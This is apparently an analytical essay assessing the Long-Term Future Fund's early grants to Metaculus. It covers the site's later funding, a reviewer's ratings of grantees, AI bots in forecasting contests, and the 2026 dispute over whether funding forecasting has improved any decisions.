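Four of the professionals also beat every bot individually, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots to a team lowered its score. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, according to Wilson, so someone still has to select the good forecasters for a crowd.

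AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. In summer 2025 a bot from the start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first to reach the top ten. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from another company, Preseen, came third. By 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest with 661 points to 621 for the best human. A year after arguing that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that it was now close to human performance. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the matter, but the leaderboard was public.

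In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won that contest for the first time. AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, before the contest ended, according to de Neufville.

A Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, so luck plays a large part, and many human entrants are amateurs who answer only a handful. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

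## How have later reviewers judged the grant and others like it?

Nobody seems to have published a review comparing what Metaculus promised in 2019 with what it built. The clearest evidence is about its plan for linked questions. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, who now runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, wrote in Asterisk (2026) that the site had tried conditional questions, which ask what will happen to Y if X happens. So Metaculus delivered at least part of that plan, though the essay doesn't say when.

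Conditional questions supply the probabilities for one link in the network the application described. Suppose forecasters give X a 40% chance, and give Y a 70% chance if X happens and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of Y should then be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. If X rises to 80%, Y should rise to 60%. The planned network would have updated Y automatically. Later funders' descriptions of Metaculus don't mention such a network, which is weak evidence that the site never built it. The former officer wrote that even the simpler conditional questions had not become popular with the people who might use the answers, and that forecasters faced serious technical obstacles.

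It is also unclear when, or whether, ordinary users got the private groups. The private copy of the site for Lagerros and Goldhaber doesn't answer this, because work on it had begun before the fund announced its grant. Metaculus clearly did develop a service for organizations, and by 2024 they could have Metaculus run tournaments on topics they chose. This service fits the purpose of the 2020 renewal better than it fits the list of features in the 2019 application.

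### Who paid for Metaculus afterwards?

Much larger grants followed. The table combines the LTFF's two grants with the five awards in Open Philanthropy's grants database.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | LTFF | $70,000 | Expanding the site and its community |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Forecasts about machine learning |
| April 2020 | LTFF | $65,000 | Making the site useful to organizations |
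| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Platform development |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Platform development |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | Platform development |
| 2025 or earlier | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Forecasting tournaments |

Open Philanthropy's awards total about $11.9 million, so the LTFF provided 1.1% of the two funders' combined funding. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022), the first large grant was meant to give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others better tools for planning, especially for extreme risks from AI and engineered pathogens. In Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024), Open Philanthropy also cited the site's strong track record. Neither record names a decision that a Metaculus forecast had improved.

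The LTFF's share of the credit could be larger or smaller than 1.1%, because it depends on what would have happened without its money. One way to divide credit is the Shapley value, which averages what each funder adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Metaculus could not have succeeded without both funders, each gets half the credit, however much it paid. If Open Philanthropy's money would have been enough without the LTFF's, the LTFF gets none. (This leaves out the Metaculus team, who deserve a share in either case.)

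The early money may have mattered, since Metaculus had its full-time leader by 2020, two years before the first multimillion-dollar grant. But Open Philanthropy hired Metaculus within about four months of the first LTFF grant, too soon for that money to have changed the site much. Metaculus also had 10,000 registered users before either funder paid it. The LTFF can reasonably claim to have helped at an early stage, but there is no public evidence that the later grants depended on that help.

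### Sempere's review of the grantees

In June 2021 Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere wanted 80% of the value of a full evaluation for 20% of the time, so he searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and judged the results himself, mostly without contacting anyone.

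| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Without the six he could find little about, the figure is 11 of 17, or 65%. By amount of money granted, the shares are 41% and 63%.

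Those six grants averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the rest. It would be wrong to count them all as failures. Sempere was at first inclined to do so, but when he followed up on some, he found that the grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. The first was of a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and whose views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected, though he didn't know whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. He rated a grant to a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, largely because its organizer said the money had kept the centre open until it could support itself.

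These ratings depend on what Sempere thought each project should have achieved, so a modest project that met modest expectations counts the same as an ambitious one that met high expectations. The percentages can't show whether hits-based giving worked, because that depends on how big the successes were. Sempere found a success rate of "30 to 40%" disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. He didn't say how he got that range, but it may refer to the six grants that beat expectations, or 35% of the 17 he could rate.

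Sempere gave no public rating of Metaculus. He shared most of his verdicts only with some of the fund's managers, because the verdicts were speculative and a mistaken one could hurt the person concerned. He also left out five grants totalling $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. Metaculus could be one of the five, since Sempere worked in the same field and Gooen, another forecasting grantee, had suggested the review. His only general finding that bears on Metaculus is mildly favourable. Grantees who were already doing the proposed work when they applied had done significantly better.

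The closest thing to a public rating of the grant is in the Long-Term Future Fund's own April 2020 report, where Habryka wrote that he had "broadly been very happy" with Metaculus's progress since the first grant. But he had recommended that grant and was now recommending another, and only a year had passed. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a review like his own.

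### Doubts about the larger grants

In 2024, an experienced forecaster judged Metaculus more harshly in an EA Forum comment under Open Philanthropy's announcement of a grantmaking programme for forecasting. The commenter thought that Metaculus and INFER, a platform meant to inform US policymakers, had been underwhelming for the money, judging by publicly visible evidence such as user activity, the quality of forecasters' explanations and usefulness to important decision-makers. They allowed that the platforms might have private influence, but doubted it was enough to make up for the weak public results.

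That criticism is about platforms that had received millions of dollars. If Metaculus had little effect after the 2022 and 2023 grants, its cost per result looks high on a budget of $8.5 million, but that is weaker evidence about whether $70,000 was a reasonable gamble in 2019.

On 25 February 2026, Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, announced that it was winding down its separate forecasting fund. The announcement came in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI tools for forecasting and reasoning. It had planned to award $8–10 million to applicants and now expected to support fewer projects. Coefficient Giving says the fund has been inactive since 30 March, but that it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI. A commenter on the EA Forum put the closed fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, but neither notice includes that total.

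Neither notice gives a reason, so the closure isn't a verdict on Metaculus or on forecasting. The same commenter thought the closure would improve the grants, because forecasting projects would presumably now have to meet the same criteria as other projects in those funds. Metaculus had already competed this way in 2019, when the LTFF considered it alongside AI safety researchers and biosecurity projects.

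### The 2026 dispute

A few weeks after the closure, Marcus Abramovitch argued that donors in effective altruism (EA) should stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year. His *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) estimates that these donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He could point to other EA grants that had lifted families out of poverty and moved hens out of cages, but he knew of hardly any forecast that had demonstrably improved an important decision.

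Abramovitch suspected that forecasting had lasted because EAs enjoy it. In his view, it lets people be right when others are wrong and feel they are improving the world's knowledge when they are mostly playing a game. He also thought that if forecasts were really useful, funders would pay teams to answer important questions rather than to build more platforms.

His total is rough. He wrote that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions, then agreed to correct the post when someone there replied that it had not. He put the total at about $125 million in one later comment and about $100 million in another, where he said he might add up the grants properly. Even if the total was $100 million, the LTFF's two grants to Metaculus made up only about a seventh of 1% of it.

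Abramovitch argues that hits-based giving doesn't justify the spending, because a funder who makes risky bets also has to stop making the ones that don't pay off. This is a good argument against renewing grants indefinitely, but not against trying a small one first. In 2019 the LTFF could not have known what seven more years and many millions of dollars would produce. His argument applies more to the 2020 renewal, which was the fund's first chance to stop, and most to the grants from 2022 onwards.

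If the LTFF's early support helped Metaculus attract $11.9 million, and Abramovitch is right that the money was wasted, then the LTFF's small grants helped cause a much larger waste. Supporters can't credit the LTFF with the later funding without also holding it partly responsible for how well that money was spent.

In the LessWrong thread on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch also compared forecasting with the best uses of charitable money, putting the cost of saving a child's life at about $5,000. At that rate, the LTFF's $135,000 could have saved about 27 children. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that most money for forecasting comes from donors concerned with AI and the long-term future, who would otherwise have spent it on other projects in those areas. The LTFF's realistic alternative was to fund another of the roughly 100 applications in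 the 2019 round, and nobody has published a comparison of the Metaculus grant with the applications the fund turned down.

### Influence that outsiders can't check

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the benefit is confidential. He said his institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that it could share few details. Its public influence, such as citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, is spread across many readers and hard to measure. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data.

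His most specific public example is about Coefficient Giving. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. Rosenberg said Coefficient Giving told his institute that this prediction had played a role in its decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks. In this case, forecasts influenced how a funder spent its money, although the account comes from the organization that made them.

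Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and said he might change his mind if he saw the private evidence. He also wanted estimates of how much each decision was worth and how much the institute's work had changed the likelihood of that decision. Without these estimates, an outsider can't tell whether the institute's advice influenced anything important.

Rosenberg's defence helps Metaculus less than it appears to, because he was mainly defending his own institute, which recruits experts and asks them about the likely effects of policies. He argued that ordinary forecasting platforms don't attract the kinds of experts policymakers rely on, and that officials can't easily cite their results in government reports. He also said that serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers had mostly begun in the last few years, well after the LTFF's grants.

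A commenter who works at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, thought people were arguing about several things at once. The commenter distinguished grants for making forecasts more accurate, spreading the practice through new platforms, building forecasting into influential institutions, and maintaining public sources of good forecasts. They saw little value in further gains in accuracy, because they knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one.

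They were more hopeful about institutions. They had investigated a grant to set up forecasting at a security think tank, and almost everyone they spoke to saw the forecasts as something like a by-product. The main benefit came from writing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking arguments into parts.

On this view, the 2019 grant to Metaculus mostly funded the spread of forecasting, and the 2020 renewal came closer to helping institutions. A public website can't easily provide the benefits the think tank valued, because the people who write and debate its questions usually don't make the decision. The commenter also thought it was too soon to say that forecasting had failed.

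### Have forecasts changed any decisions?

As a concrete example, Habryka told Abramovitch that he consulted Manifold and other prediction markets every week. He had used markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, the conference venue his organization runs in Berkeley, and they had helped him decide how many emergency bags to keep there. Abramovitch found this interesting but said it did not change his mind. He later called it probably one of the two best defences he had seen.

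The example shows that forecasts can affect plans, but Habryka was already an enthusiast and the markets he described were not on Metaculus. Another commenter pointed out that markets may understate this risk because traders couldn't use their winnings after the end of the world. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear attack is 4%, and a quarter of such attacks would make money worthless. A trader who cares only about outcomes in which money still matters would value a $1 contract at 0.03 ÷ 0.99, or about 3 cents, and anyone who read that price as a 3% chance would prepare too little.

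The other defence Abramovitch singled out came from the economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects predictions about social science experiments. She said she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts to help work out how many participants it needs. An effect half as large generally takes four times as many people to detect. She found that averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and that further adjustments brought the total reduction to about 84%. Even five forecasts gave much of the benefit from averaging.

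Her forecasters often know the subject well, though. Another commenter doubted that detailed technical questions on Metaculus would benefit as much from averaging. Someone who had posted questions there because they wanted the answers said they usually didn't change their mind as a result, because the questions tended to attract few forecasts.

People have used Metaculus itself in a few cases. The former technology officer learned about COVID-19 from the site in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. In March 2025, GiveWell, which researches the most cost-effective charities, used forecasts from Metaculus contributors, along with other sources, to estimate how far the United States would cut its spending on global health. That is a serious use by a major funder, but we can't tell from it whether GiveWell would have made different grants without the forecasts.

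Metaculus has also helped some people find work. One lawyer said he could not have become involved with the research group Epoch AI without being one of the site's best forecasters. He later co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow. Habryka had valued this benefit in 2019, but Abramovitch thought Metaculus had rarely led to jobs. He guessed that only five to ten previously unknown people had found roles through forecasting of any kind.

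The former officer concluded that Metaculus had produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". This is probably the most informed public criticism of the site, because he helped run it. His company now sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in arguing that older methods have fallen short. But his complaint is that few institutions use the forecasts, and he does not dispute their quality.

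His research also gives one reason to think a site like Metaculus needs charitable money. Abramovitch had argued that the market would have paid for forecasting platforms anyway. Commercial prediction markets have grown greatly, but mostly through questions unlike those the LTFF wanted answered. The former officer examined about 194,000 questions on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from 2024 to early 2026, and classed only 6,797 (3.5%) as potentially useful. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi was on sports, and questions about health and climate attracted few traders.

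The Swift Centre's representative thought donors had spent too much on forecasting platforms, but would still give hundreds of thousands of dollars to maintain a few core ones, including Metaculus, as a public service. A forecaster at the same organization liked Metaculus but thought it had received a lot of money over five years without clearly changing much. Both were criticizing spending on the scale of Open Philanthropy's grants, and the LTFF's $135,000 over two years would fit within the amount the representative would still give.
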